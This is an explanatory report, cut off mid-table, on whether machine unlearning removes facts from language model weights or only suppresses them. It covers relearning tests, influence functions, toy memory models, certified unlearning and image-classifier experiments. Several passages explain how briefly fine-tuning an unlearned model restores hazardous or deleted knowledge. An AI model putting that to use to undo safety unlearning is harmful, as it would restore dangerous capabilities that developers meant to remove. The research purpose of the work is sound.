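# Can small fine-tuning updates erase what a language model learned in pretraining?

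## The argument, step by step

Machine unlearning means trying to remove something a trained model has learned without retraining it from scratch. Developers use it when someone asks for their personal data to be deleted, when a publisher disputes the use of copyrighted text, or when a language model has learned something that could help someone build a bioweapon. The usual methods seem to work because the model stops giving answers that reveal the targeted information, but those answers often come back.

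In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) started with Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta that could match major events of the twentieth century with their years. They applied unlearning until its accuracy on such questions dropped, then briefly trained it on the correct years for four fifths of the events. Accuracy on the remaining fifth also recovered to near its old level. The new training contained none of those events, and the date of one event is little help in guessing the date of another, so most of those dates must have been in the model all along.

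According to one explanation, this result is unavoidable. Unlearning changes the network's parameters only slightly, while the network stores each fact in many overlapping places, so the change can block access to a fact but cannot destroy it. The explanation is hard to test when stated this loosely, so it helps to define the terms first and then examine each part of the claim.

### Weights, training and unlearning

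A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Llama 3 8B has about eight billion. The model takes in a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Pretraining sets the weights, starting from random values. The training procedure runs the model over an enormous body of text, scores how badly it predicted each next token (the loss), and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of each move. Facts enter the weights through these adjustments because encoding them makes some of the text easier to predict.

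Fine-tuning continues the same procedure from the pretrained weights, with far less text and smaller updates. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) put the usual fine-tuning learning rate at 10 to 1,000 times lower than the average pretraining rate. Most unlearning methods for language models are fine-tuning with an unusual objective. They use a forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, the data on which the model should still perform well.

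The plainest such objective is gradient difference (GD):

$$L_{\text{GD}} = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \, L_{\text{retain}}$$

Training minimizes the total. Because the first term has a minus sign, this makes the model worse at predicting the forget set, while the second term keeps it good at predicting the retain set. The coefficient α sets the balance between the two terms. At α = 0, only the first term remains, and the method becomes plain gradient ascent, with nothing to protect the model's other abilities.

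Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the forget-set answers as dispreferred. It penalises the new model for giving them as much probability as the original model did, and the penalty shrinks as that probability falls. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on activations, the intermediate values the network computes as it processes a text, rather than on outputs. *DETER* (2026) describes RMU as steering the activations on forget-set material toward a random vector while preserving those on retained data.

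None of these objectives measures whether the information has left the weights. GD and NPO measure the model's outputs, and RMU measures its activations on particular texts. In *Position*, which argues that the field overuses the word "unlearning", Yoon, Jun and No (2026) accordingly classify gradient ascent and NPO as suppression of outputs, and methods that distort activations as obfuscation. This classification is based on what the methods are designed to do, though, and a method designed only to change outputs might still destroy information.

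### Suppression and removal

Suppression means the model stops producing a fact while its weights still contain the information. Removal, or erasure, means the weights contain no information about the fact, so no later procedure can recover it from them.

Deeb and Roger make removal exact with an example. Was the World Health Organization founded in 1948 or in 1949? The answer is 1948. Now imagine a second world in which it was 1949 and all the texts give that year, and suppose that a developer trains a model in each world and then unlearns the date in each. If the unlearning removed the information, someone who inspects the two sets of weights, with any tool whatever, can do no better than a coin toss at matching model to world. If it merely suppressed the date, the right tool will tell them apart. In symbols, let Y be the true answer, a random variable, θ the weights after training, and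 U the unlearning procedure. Then U removes the fact if and only if

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about the other. With two equally likely years it lies between zero and one bit. Deeb and Roger restrict the definition to questions whose answers are practically impossible to guess from general knowledge, since a model that has lost the date can still rule out the year 1200.

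An older standard compares the unlearned model with a counterfactual model, which the same training would have produced without the forget set. Yoon and colleagues defend a version in which unlearning is exact when the resulting models have the same probability distribution as models retrained without that data, and approximate when the two distributions are close under some stated measure. If a fact is unguessable and appears only in the forget set, the counterfactual model has zero mutual information with the answer, so matching that model is enough for removal. Matching it is not necessary, because a network of random weights also carries no information about the WHO but is very different from the counterfactual model.

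Nobody can compute the mutual information for a real model, because that would require pretraining models on data from invented worlds. Researchers instead use relearning tests, in which they train the unlearned model further and check whether it regains the knowledge faster, or more fully, than a model that never had it would learn it.

An experiment by Jain and colleagues shows why it is important to compare a fine-tuned model with one that never had the knowledge. They pretrained small models to write simple stories with specified features, such as a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. One of the fine-tuned models put a twist in 12% of its stories, the same share as a control whose pretraining data had contained no twists. Both models were then trained on stories with twists. After 30 steps the fine-tuned model wrote them 56% of the time and the control 31%; after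 300 steps the figures were 69% and 44%. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up. Without the control, a reader could attribute the jump from 12% to 56% to ordinary learning. The percentages come from an automatic classifier. Some of the other fine-tuned models were still writing twists in at least half of their stories when the test began, so the matched pair is a more informative comparison.

A relearning test can show that knowledge remains in the weights, but not that it has been removed. If the model regains the knowledge too quickly to be learning it from scratch, the weights still held it. If the knowledge doesn't return, it may be gone, or the tester may have used the wrong data or learning rate. Deeb and Roger's version of the test trains the model on some of the forgotten facts and checks whether it recovers the others. They concede that an unlearning method that hid each fact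 in a separate part of the network might pass this test without removing anything.

### The premises

With these terms the argument has four premises.

1. The unlearning update is small: it moves the weights only a short distance from the pretrained model.
2. The update leaves the model in the pretrained basin.
3. The network stores each fact redundantly and in superposition, across many layers.
4. An update of this kind can change the model's access to a fact, but it cannot remove every copy.

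Therefore unlearning suppresses facts and does not remove them.

Premise 1 is a matter of measurement. The usual yardstick is weight distance, the Euclidean (L2) length of the difference between the unlearned weights θ′ and the original weights θ:

$$\lVert \theta' - \theta \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (\theta'_i - \theta_i)^2}$$

Some researchers divide this distance by the length of θ so that they can compare models of different sizes. Very different updates can have the same distance. If each of eight billion weights moves by 0.00001, the distance is about 0.9. If 800,000 weights move by 0.001 each and the rest don't change, the distance is also about 0.9. The second update changes only one ten-thousandth of the weights, but it moves each of them a hundred times as far. The two updates might have very different effects on a stored fact.

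Only some of the evidence for premise 1 concerns language models. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) measured weight distance in small image classifiers, and hypothesised that unlearning changes the weights of large language models very little. In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) studied language models of about seven billion weights. They report a cosine similarity above 0.999 between old and new weights in the normalisation layers and in the final matrix that turns activations into token probabilities. However, cosine similarity compares directions, and at 0.999 two vectors of equal length can still differ by about 4.5% of that length. Hong and colleagues also set these parts of the network aside as minor.

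Premise 2 can also be measured. A basin is a connected region of possible weight values where the loss stays low. The common test checks whether the loss rises along the straight line between the original model's weights and the unlearned model's. Premise 1 does not guarantee the result, since a small update can cross a region of high loss and a large one can stay within a wide basin. Staying in the basin does not by itself show whether the forgotten fact is still in the model, because a good unlearning method tries to keep the loss low on the retain set.

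Premise 3 combines redundancy and superposition, which the literature tends to conflate. Redundancy means that the network stores enough of a fact in several places that the others suffice when one is disabled. Superposition means that the network stores more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions that share neurons and weights. Redundancy would obstruct erasure by leaving a spare copy behind. Superposition would make it hard to remove an unwanted fact without damaging wanted ones stored in the same weights, and the retain term in the training objective penalises that damage. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes knowledge as "distributed and entangled across parameters", which is closer to superposition. A fact distributed over twenty layers with no spare copy would be fragile, since damage to any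 one layer could break it. Experiments that disable parts of a network can test whether a particular fact is stored redundantly, and toy models can show superposition. The networks in *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), for example, compress many features into a smaller hidden vector, where a small output and a weakened internal trace turn out to be different outcomes. The claim that every fact in a large model is stored in both ways is a generalisation from individual cases.

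The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which is an inference. An experiment can show that copies of a fact survived a particular unlearning run, but under premise 4 they must survive any run of that kind, which does not follow from the first three premises. Learning one obscure date may have changed the weights only slightly during pretraining. If so, a similarly small update might undo that change, provided that someone knew the right direction. The difficulty might be finding that update, since objectives such as GD do not search for it.

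Part of the chain can be observed directly in very small networks. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to recognise logical clauses (such as "variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true") and could read each clause off the weights. Gradient ascent stopped the networks from recognising a chosen clause but barely changed the direction of its pattern in the weights. The cosine distance between the old and new patterns was at most 0.002, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated. Further training on the clause restored it after a median of 7 passes through the data, and training only on the other clauses restored it within 60 passes in 46% of cases. Kodama and colleagues also tried distillation, in which a second network learns to imitate the first on data without the clause. The second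 network's patterns were unrelated to the old ones, training on the clause took 17 passes to restore it, and training on the other clauses never restored it.

Premise 1 would lead us to expect this. But the networks have only two layers, so storage across many layers cannot explain why the clause survived gradient ascent. Knowledge can survive a small update simply because the training barely affected it, so the argument may depend less on premise 3 than it appears to.

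### Three readings of the conclusion

The claim that unlearning suppresses knowledge can be about the methods people use, what weight distance indicates, or what any small update could achieve, and each version needs different evidence.

Most of the literature claims that existing fine-tuning methods tend to leave pretrained knowledge in place. Hong and colleagues conclude that "current" fine-tuning-based methods change how a model retrieves knowledge but don't remove it from the feed-forward layers, which many researchers take to be the network's main store of facts. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) claims that under existing methods some neurons learn to suppress the display of the target knowledge, which remains in the network. Shankar and colleagues found no family of methods in their survey that achieves forgetting in the strict sense of matching a model retrained without the data.

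Jain and colleagues similarly argue that fine-tuning in general rarely alters a pretrained capability and typically learns a "wrapper" over it, a small, localised transformation of what the capability already computes. In one experiment, they took models pretrained to count one letter in a string and fine-tuned them to count another. When the fine-tuning used a low learning rate and the models could rely on a shortcut based on the old count, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the original skill. Larger learning rates sometimes did change the underlying computation. These exceptions are consistent with a general tendency for capabilities to survive fine-tuning, but that tendency doesn't rule out another method erasing them.

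On the diagnostic reading, a small weight distance is a sign of suppression. Siddiqui and colleagues hypothesize that vulnerability to relearning may be associated with a failure to move "far enough" from the pretrained model. This could give developers a warning that is easy to compute, and it could be right even if distance has no causal role. But a large distance would not prove removal, because reordering the neurons within a layer, together with their connections, can change the weights substantially while leaving every output exactly the same.

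The strongest reading, impossibility, is that no small update, by any method, can remove a pretrained fact. A single counterexample would refute it. None of the works discussed here asserts it, and the closest results do not establish it. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), on models that handle both images and text, contains a proof that, under stated assumptions, forgetting pretrained knowledge must reduce the model's performance on knowledge it should keep. Such a loss does not make removal impossible, and the proof concerns the model's score on the target knowledge, which suppression can lower as well as removal. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, report that fine-tuning suppresses behaviour quickly but does wear away the underlying representations if it continues for orders of magnitude longer. By then the weights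 have drifted, so the finding is evidence against the claim that fine-tuning cannot erase knowledge, but it leaves open whether a small update can. Establishing impossibility would require proving that every set of weights within a given distance of the pretrained model, however an unlearning procedure arrived at it, still carries information about the answer.

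## What theory says about small updates and erasure

A single set of weights would refute the claim that small updates cannot erase a fact, if those weights were close to the pretrained model's and contained no information about the fact. The obvious candidate is the counterfactual model, meaning the one that the same pretraining would have produced without the fact. If it is close to the original, a small update could in principle reach it, so a small weight distance would not imply that the fact is still there.

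### How far away the counterfactual model lies

Statisticians have a standard estimate of this distance, the influence function. Suppose that training has found the weights θ* with the lowest average loss over n examples. At that point the gradients of the n examples add up to zero. Take away one example, z, and they no longer do: a small slope of size ∇L/n remains, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss on z. The lowest point therefore moves, and how far it moves depends on how sharply the loss curves. The Hessian H, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, measures that curvature. To first order,

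$$\theta^*_{-z} \approx \theta^* + \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla L_z(\theta^*)$$

A model with one weight gives a simple example. The weight learns the average of n independent numbers by minimising half the squared distance to each. Then H is 1, and the formula estimates that removing one number, z, shifts the weight by (θ* − z)/n. The exact shift is (θ* − z)/(n − 1). With a million numbers, the average moves by only about a millionth of the gap between z and the average, yet the new average carries no information about z. A small update can therefore remove everything a model learned from an example.

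The formula assumes that the loss is strongly convex, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022, *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*). Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets these conditions, and the formula's estimates for it agree well with actual retraining. Deep networks usually violate them. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), which introduced the technique to machine learning, reported a good match even for a small convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits, but it retrained the network from the already trained weights rather than from scratch. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found the estimates fairly accurate for shallow networks and often wrong for deeper ones.

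Bae and colleagues split the error into five parts and found that three of them dominate. The largest conceptual gap is that the formula describes retraining from θ*, while the counterfactual model starts from random weights, and a deep network has many low points where training might end. The second gap comes from damping, a constant that researchers add to the Hessian to make it invertible, which acts as a penalty on moving away from θ*. The third arises because developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so some of the change under retraining comes only from training for longer. The formula did approximate well the result of removing an example while keeping the network's predictions close to those it already made. That constraint keeps the solution near the original model, so it may still contain the fact.

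*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) showed that the weights of two runs, one with a training example and one without it, diverge as training goes on, and that influence functions lose their predictive power even when training involves no randomness. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) derives influence functions without assuming convexity, as the limit of a method that differentiates through every step of training. Because real training is random in its initial weights and data order, the paper also treats the counterfactual as a probability distribution over models. On this view, there is no single counterfactual model whose distance from the original one could measure. Two runs on identical data can end far apart, so the distance from the original to one retrained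 model may reflect the random seed more than the missing fact.

For language models, the evidence is indirect. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of GPT-2-type models, one on a full corpus and one on the same corpus without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether influence functions pick out the withheld sentences. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, though many did not contain the pattern or fact itself. The study tested how well influence functions rank examples but did not establish how far the weights shift. They also note that estimates for single examples tend to miss the effects of groups, which matters for any fact repeated across many documents in a pretraining corpus.

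No theorem shows that a counterfactual model lies close to a deep network. But premise 4 of the argument needs a theorem in the other direction, showing that every model without the fact is far away. The one-weight example shows that an update's small size does not by itself prevent erasure. If small updates can't erase a fact from a deep network, the reason must be the way networks store facts.

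### One fact in a crowded memory

Superposition is the first candidate explanation for how a small update could erase what a model learned. The two toy examples below are illustrations made up for this report, not findings from the literature, and both can be worked by hand.

Let a matrix W store facts as pairs of vectors. Each key k, of length 1, stands for a subject, such as the founding of the World Health Organization, and each value v stands for the answer:

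$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$$

Multiplying W by a key reads out the answer:

$$W k_j = v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_i$$

If the keys are orthogonal, the second term is zero and the readout contains only the requested fact. In the simplest form of superposition, there are more keys than dimensions, so some keys must overlap and each readout contains traces of other facts.

Now remove the fact stored under a key k with the update

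$$W' = W(I - k k^\top) = W - (Wk)k^\top$$

The factor in brackets deletes the component along k from every stored key, so reading under k gives exactly zero. It also turns k itself into the zero vector, so its value v drops out of the sum and no entry of W′ depends on v. Provided that the other answers reveal nothing about v, W′ has zero mutual information with v, which is removal in Deeb and Roger's sense, however much the keys overlap.

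The update also weakens other facts, and the loss is greater for facts whose keys are more similar to k. If another key has overlap c with k, its value keeps a fraction 1 − c² of its original strength. That fraction is 99% at an overlap of 0.1 and 19% at an overlap of 0.9.

If W stores 10,000 facts with orthogonal keys, and every key and value has length 1, then W has length 100 and the update that erases one fact has length 1, or 1% of W. Those keys do not overlap, but they need 10,000 dimensions. Storing the same number of facts in 1,000 dimensions, with keys and values in random directions, increases the update to about 3.3% of the length of W, because it must also cancel interference from the other facts. On average, each of the other facts loses about 0.1% of its value. Superposition alone therefore does not prevent a small update from erasing a fact exactly.

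The example assumes that the developer knows k. In a language model, many phrasings can retrieve the same fact, each phrasing produces different activations, and the developer has no list of keys. The result also depends on how training stored the facts in the matrix. Suppose that the keys overlap but are linearly independent, and that training has adjusted W until each key returns exactly its own answer. Then W stores v along a direction slightly different from k, and the update above leaves part of it behind. Another update of the same form would remove all of it, but the developer would also need the other keys to compute that update.

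The toy memory also shows why the starting point of retraining matters. When W reproduces a fact perfectly, the loss on that example has zero gradient, so the influence formula predicts that removing the example will leave W unchanged. Retraining from the existing weights confirms this, because with orthogonal keys, training on the remaining data doesn't alter the stored fact. The fact would be missing only if W were retrained from zero.

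### Two copies that cancel

With one layer, ordinary training finds the erasing update. If the developer minimises half the squared length of the output Wk, one gradient step of size 1 produces W − (Wk)kᵀ, the same update as before. Ordinary training can fail when there are two copies.

Suppose two layers each add v to the output, so the model produces 2v. The first layer receives a key of length 1, and the second receives a key of length 3. Gradient descent on the squared output changes each layer's weights in proportion to the length of its key. The layer then multiplies the changed weights by the same key, so its contribution shifts in proportion to the squared length. The shifts are in a ratio of 1 to 9, so the first layer makes 10% of the correction and the second makes 90%.

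| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | v | v | 2v |
| Correction | −0.2v | −1.8v | −2v |
| After unlearning | 0.8v | −0.8v | 0 |

The output is now zero, so the gradient is also zero and training stops. But most of the fact is still in the first layer, which gives 0.8v when read by itself. Any change that disturbs the cancellation between the layers brings some of the fact back. For example, weakening the second layer by a tenth returns 0.08v to the output.

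A small update could have erased the fact completely. With v of length 1, the update in the table has length 0.63, and an update that deletes both copies has length 1.05, about 1.7 times as long. Both would be small in a memory with thousands of facts. Bae and colleagues note that gradient descent on a quadratic loss converges to the solution nearest its starting point. Here, the nearest weights with zero output still contain the fact, so gradient descent ended at the shorter update.

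Storing a fact in more than one place does not guarantee that it survives, either. If the two keys had been equally long, the correction would have split evenly and erased both copies. The fact survives because the layers that hold it do not match the layers that receive most of the gradient. An objective that penalised each layer's contribution separately would erase both copies, if the developer knew which layers to include. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models store spare copies of facts.

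### When unlearning leaves the minimum

Premise 2 says that the update leaves the model in the pretrained basin. Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, work out when unlearning stays close to the trained minimum and when it breaks away. They study a version of gradient difference. Near the minimum, with w as the deviation from the trained weights, one step is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\left[(1-\alpha) H_r - \alpha H_f\right] w_t$$

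where η is the learning rate, α is now the weight on forgetting rather than on retention, and H_r and H_f are the average Hessians of the retain and forget examples in the current batch. Consider one direction in weight space, and ignore the randomness of batches. At α = 0.3 and a small learning rate, the deviation grows only if the forget set's curvature in that direction is more than 7/3 of the retain set's. Otherwise it shrinks, and the model drifts back to the weights it started from, having forgotten nothing.

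Random batches add noise, which can drive the weights out even where the averages would hold them in. Chang and Khanna's criterion for this depends on coherence, σ, a measure of how far the loss of different examples curves in the same directions. The weights diverge if

$$\frac{\eta\, S\, \lambda_{\max}(D)}{\sigma} \geq \sqrt{2}, \qquad S = \alpha n_r \sqrt{\frac{n_f - B}{B}} + (1-\alpha) n_f \sqrt{\frac{n_r - B}{B}}$$

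Here D is a weighted mix of the retain and forget Hessians, and λ_max(D) is its largest eigenvalue. The sizes of the retain and forget sets are n_r and n_f, and B is the batch size. A higher learning rate, smaller batches and lower coherence make escape easier. In simulations with 50 retain and 50 forget examples and artificial Hessians, the boundary between convergence and divergence was close to the predicted one.

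The analysis assumes that the loss is quadratic near the minimum and that every training example has zero gradient there, which in practice means the model fits each example almost perfectly. Small image classifiers can come close to this, but a language model does not if its predictions for most next tokens in its training text remain uncertain.

Chang and Khanna conclude that "the more you memorize, the easier you forget". They study a two-layer convolutional network trained on images that combine a signal common to all examples with random noise specific to each. When the signal is weak, the network fits the data by memorising the noise. Random noise vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so different examples curve the loss in different directions. Coherence is then low, and the weights escape the minimum easily. When the signal is strong, the examples curve the loss in shared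 directions, and descent on the retain set cancels ascent on the forget set.

The proof does not establish whether coherence is larger at very low or very high signal. It compares only upper bounds, which differ by a factor of at most two and each hold only up to an unspecified constant. The experiments give more direct support. Chang and Khanna trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 photographs with different amounts of added noise, then unlearned a tenth of the images. After 450 steps, the average loss on those images was 2.5 with the least noise, 2.9 with a medium amount and 5.6 with the most. The first two are indistinguishable, given standard deviations of 2.3 and 1.3.

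In this work, unlearning succeeds if the loss on the forget set rises or the weights escape the minimum. Under the quadratic approximation, convergence means failure, because the weights return to where they began. Divergence shows that the weights have left the minimum, but not that the knowledge has been removed, because the approximation doesn't cover where the weights go next or what they still contain.

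The relation to memorisation reverses under a different measure of success. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) scored unlearned image classifiers by how closely their accuracy matched that of a model retrained without the forget set. For most methods, more memorised examples were harder to unlearn. This follows almost directly from their definition, which counts an example as memorised if the model gets it right only when it was in the training data. The original model already treats a barely memorised example much as the retrained model would, so unlearning has little to change. Both findings can hold, since a model's output on a memorised example may be easy to change but still need to change a lot to match the retrained model's. An unguessable date is a memorised example in this sense. But Chang and Khanna leave verbatim memorisation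 in language models as an open problem, and Zhao and colleagues' score cannot distinguish suppression from removal because it compares only accuracies.

The two groups agree more closely about overlap. Zhao and colleagues found unlearning harder when the network represents the retain and forget sets in similar ways, and Chang and Khanna's cancelling gradients could explain why. Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, analyse the same kind of cancellation in a two-layer network. They propose using some of the model's weights to learn the retain set and the rest to deliberately overfit the forget set, so that the opposing gradients interfere less. In their tests on image classifiers, this split helped most with highly memorised examples. This is consistent with the toy examples, in which much depends on which weights the update changes.

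### Elasticity

A different theory attributes the fragility of fine-tuning to the volume of pretraining data. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) study alignment, the fine-tuning that makes a model helpful and harmless. They argue that models are elastic, meaning that they resist changes to their pretrained behaviour and revert towards it when trained further.

Their theorem treats a language model as a compressor. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in few bits, so a lower loss means better compression. Let D₁ be a large dataset, such as the pretraining corpus, D₂ a small one, such as the alignment data, and D₃ a still smaller disturbance. As D₃ grows, compression gets worse on both of the others, at rates related by

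$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \quad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

where γ is a normalised compression rate (lower is better) and Θ means "equal up to constant factors". If the pretraining corpus is 10,000 times the size of the alignment data, the model loses its fit to the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the stiffer spring less, and the volume of data plays the part of stiffness.

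The theorem's assumptions make it hard to apply to unlearning, though with the unlearning data as D₂ it seems to predict that a little further training will undo the unlearning. The theorem concerns one model trained jointly on all three datasets, so it doesn't account for the order of training, which is central to a relearning test. It also assumes that the model learns the probabilities of responses down to a fixed depth and encodes them optimally. The datasets must be distinct and independent, and the probabilities in each must follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses have a large share of the probability and many others split the rest. Ji and colleagues call the Pareto assumption the main limitation of their theory.

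The theorem concerns average compression over a whole corpus. A rare fact makes up almost none of that average, so the size of the corpus gives no special protection to a single fact, such as a date. The theorem also doesn't involve weights or distances between them. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on the theory, describes deeper alignment as a larger deviation from a stable pretrained configuration, with a stronger force pulling the model back. This suggests a force that grows with distance in weight space, which the theorem does not establish. Unlike the theorem, Luo and colleagues' theory of fast and slow forgetting follows a model through a long run of fine-tuning.

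The experiments are more convincing than the theory. To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved each at three stages. Training later versions on the answers of earlier ones gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, although the margin ranged from substantial (0.167 against 0.235) to negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). To test rebound, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models that had seen more examples of the first kind began with better scores, but their scores fell faster. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. These experiments all concern broad habits of behaviour, and a model's return to an old habit doesn't show whether any particular fact survived in its weights.

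### The noise in certified unlearning

Certified unlearning is the branch of theory that offers guarantees of removal. It asks that the unlearned model be statistically hard to tell from one that never used the forget set. In the version that Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) adopt in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, a procedure U is certified at level (ε, δ) if, for every set T of possible weights,

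$$\Pr[U(D) \in T] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[U(D_r) \in T] + \delta$$

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. D is the full training data and D_r the retained part, to which U applies the same procedure with nothing to delete. At ε = δ = 0 the two distributions are identical. The guarantee bears directly on the example of the two worlds in which the WHO was founded in different years. If only the forget set mentions the date, D_r is the same in both worlds, so both unlearned models are close to one common distribution and therefore close to each other. Small values of ε and δ leave an inspector with little better than a coin toss, whatever tool he uses.

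The usual way to obtain the guarantee has two steps. First estimate the weights that retraining would produce, then add random Gaussian noise to every weight to hide the remaining error. If the estimate lies within a distance Δ of the retrained weights, noise with standard deviation

$$\sigma \geq \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2 \ln(1.25/\delta)}$$

is enough. (This σ has nothing to do with coherence.) The noise must scale with Δ because the inspector sees one draw from one of two clouds whose centres lie Δ apart. If the clouds are narrow compared with the gap, a single draw gives the answer away.

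In a large model, hiding a small difference with noise takes a very large update. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation σ of 9.7Δ. Across eight billion weights, the noise vector has a length of about 870,000Δ.

The formula gives how much noise is needed to hide a difference whose direction the developer doesn't know, so it doesn't prove that small updates cannot erase. In the toy memory, the developer knew the direction, and a short update without any noise removed the fact completely. The certificate also requires less noise when the estimate is closer to the retrained weights.

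Deep networks make Δ hard to bound. Zhang and colleagues estimate the retrained weights with a Newton step, which uses the same inverse Hessian as the influence function. To prove a bound without convexity, they assume the Hessian changes at a limited rate, cap the length of the weight vector, and add a large damping constant λ. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the proven bound on the error was 35,078 without damping and 43.8 at λ = 10,000. The measured error barely fell, from 26.5 to 26.2. Heavy damping shrinks the Newton step almost to nothing, so the step probably brought the weights very little closer to the retrained ones.

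On the images it was supposed to forget, the certified network also performed more like the original network than like a retrained one. Its F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, was 87.8 on those images, against 88.0 for the original and 82.7 for the retrained network. Zhang and colleagues had to treat the constants in their assumptions as adjustable settings because nobody can compute them for a real network, and they acknowledge that this makes the stated level of certification imprecise.

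Later methods try to avoid estimating the retrained model. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) fine-tunes with noise and clips either the gradients or the weights. Clipping helps because two weight vectors of length at most C can never be more than 2C apart, though this bound is usually much larger than the actual distance. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) replaces the worst-case bound with an estimate of how close the two models are. This permits much less noise when they are close, but the certificate is valid only if the estimate is correct.

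The remaining trade-off is between the guarantee and a usable model. *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) reports reasonable performance only at very high values of ε, both for its own method and for every other certified method it tested. Even an ε of 10 would allow some outcomes to be 22,000 times as likely under one model as under the other, which guarantees very little. *SoK* (2026), a survey, still lists non-convexity as a key barrier to certification in deep networks. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) comes closest to addressing how much noise one particular example needs, which would be the relevant quantity for a single fact. For models trained with noise, it gives a full certificate only for ridge regression, a linear method, because nobody yet knows how to bound one example's effect on the non-linear training of a deep network.

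## How far unlearning moves the weights, and what the distance predicts

In theory, a small update can erase a fact, but experiments are needed to tell whether the small updates made by existing methods do so. The cleanest experiments use image classifiers, because small classifiers are practical to retrain from scratch for comparison.

### Recovery without the forgotten images

Siddiqui and colleagues trained ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The forget set was 500 of these images, a tenth of the "airplane" class. They also trained a second network, the counterfactual model, from the same starting weights on the other 49,500 images.

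When the forget set contained typical or randomly chosen airplanes, the retrained network labelled nearly all of them correctly, so a correct label didn't show whether a network had trained on the image. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore focused on atypical images, which a network tends to get wrong unless it has trained on them. In image classification, these are the closest equivalent to a date that can't be guessed. The retrained network labelled just under half of them correctly.

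Several unlearning methods seemed to match the network retrained without the forget set. SCRUB pushes the network's output probabilities on the forget set away from the original ones, Circuit Breakers does something similar to the activations, and random relabelling trains the network on random labels for the forget-set images. After each of these, accuracy on the forget set was around 50%. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks for ten passes through only the retained images, and accuracy on the forgotten images rose to nearly 100%. The retrained network stayed just under 50% after the same extra training. The retained images could not have taught the networks those labels, so the information must have survived unlearning.

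A common privacy test, membership inference, did not predict that the forgotten labels would come back. It is used to tell whether an image was in the training data, and the version that Siddiqui and colleagues used was right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB, compared with 50% for guessing. Their version was simple, and a stronger one might have done better. The labels came back less completely when the extra training used photographs that the network had never seen instead of the retained images.

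The pattern held when the 500 atypical images came from all ten classes, and also on CIFAR-100. On Imagenette, a set of higher-resolution photographs, SCRUB had forgotten less to begin with. Its accuracy on the forget set rose from 86% to 93% with training on retained images, while the retrained network's fell from 68% to 64%.

### Moving further away

Some methods resisted better. One, called catastrophic forgetting, fine-tunes the network on the retained images with weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights. Another, L1 Sparse, uses a penalty that pushes many weights towards zero. Siddiqui and colleagues measured the distance between each unlearned network and the original. These two methods had moved the weights further than SCRUB, Circuit Breakers or random relabelling. They also tested whether accuracy drops along the straight line between the two networks, but distance predicted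 resistance more reliably.

They then designed methods to increase the distance. Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and fine-tunes the network on the retained images. For 11 million weights, the noise alone has a length of about 66. Weight Dist Reg instead rewards distance during training, by minimising

$$L = L_{\text{retain}} - \lambda \lVert \theta' - \theta \rVert_2$$

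where λ sets the size of the reward. Both methods were much more resistant than the earlier ones. The table compares Weight Distortion with catastrophic forgetting on CIFAR-10, where "further training" means training on the retained images only.

| Method | Passes of unlearning | Forget-set accuracy after unlearning | Forget-set accuracy after further training | Test accuracy after further training |
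|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic forgetting | 1 | 100% | 100% | 93.7% |
| Catastrophic forgetting | 100 | 41.8% | 66.1% | 92.8% |
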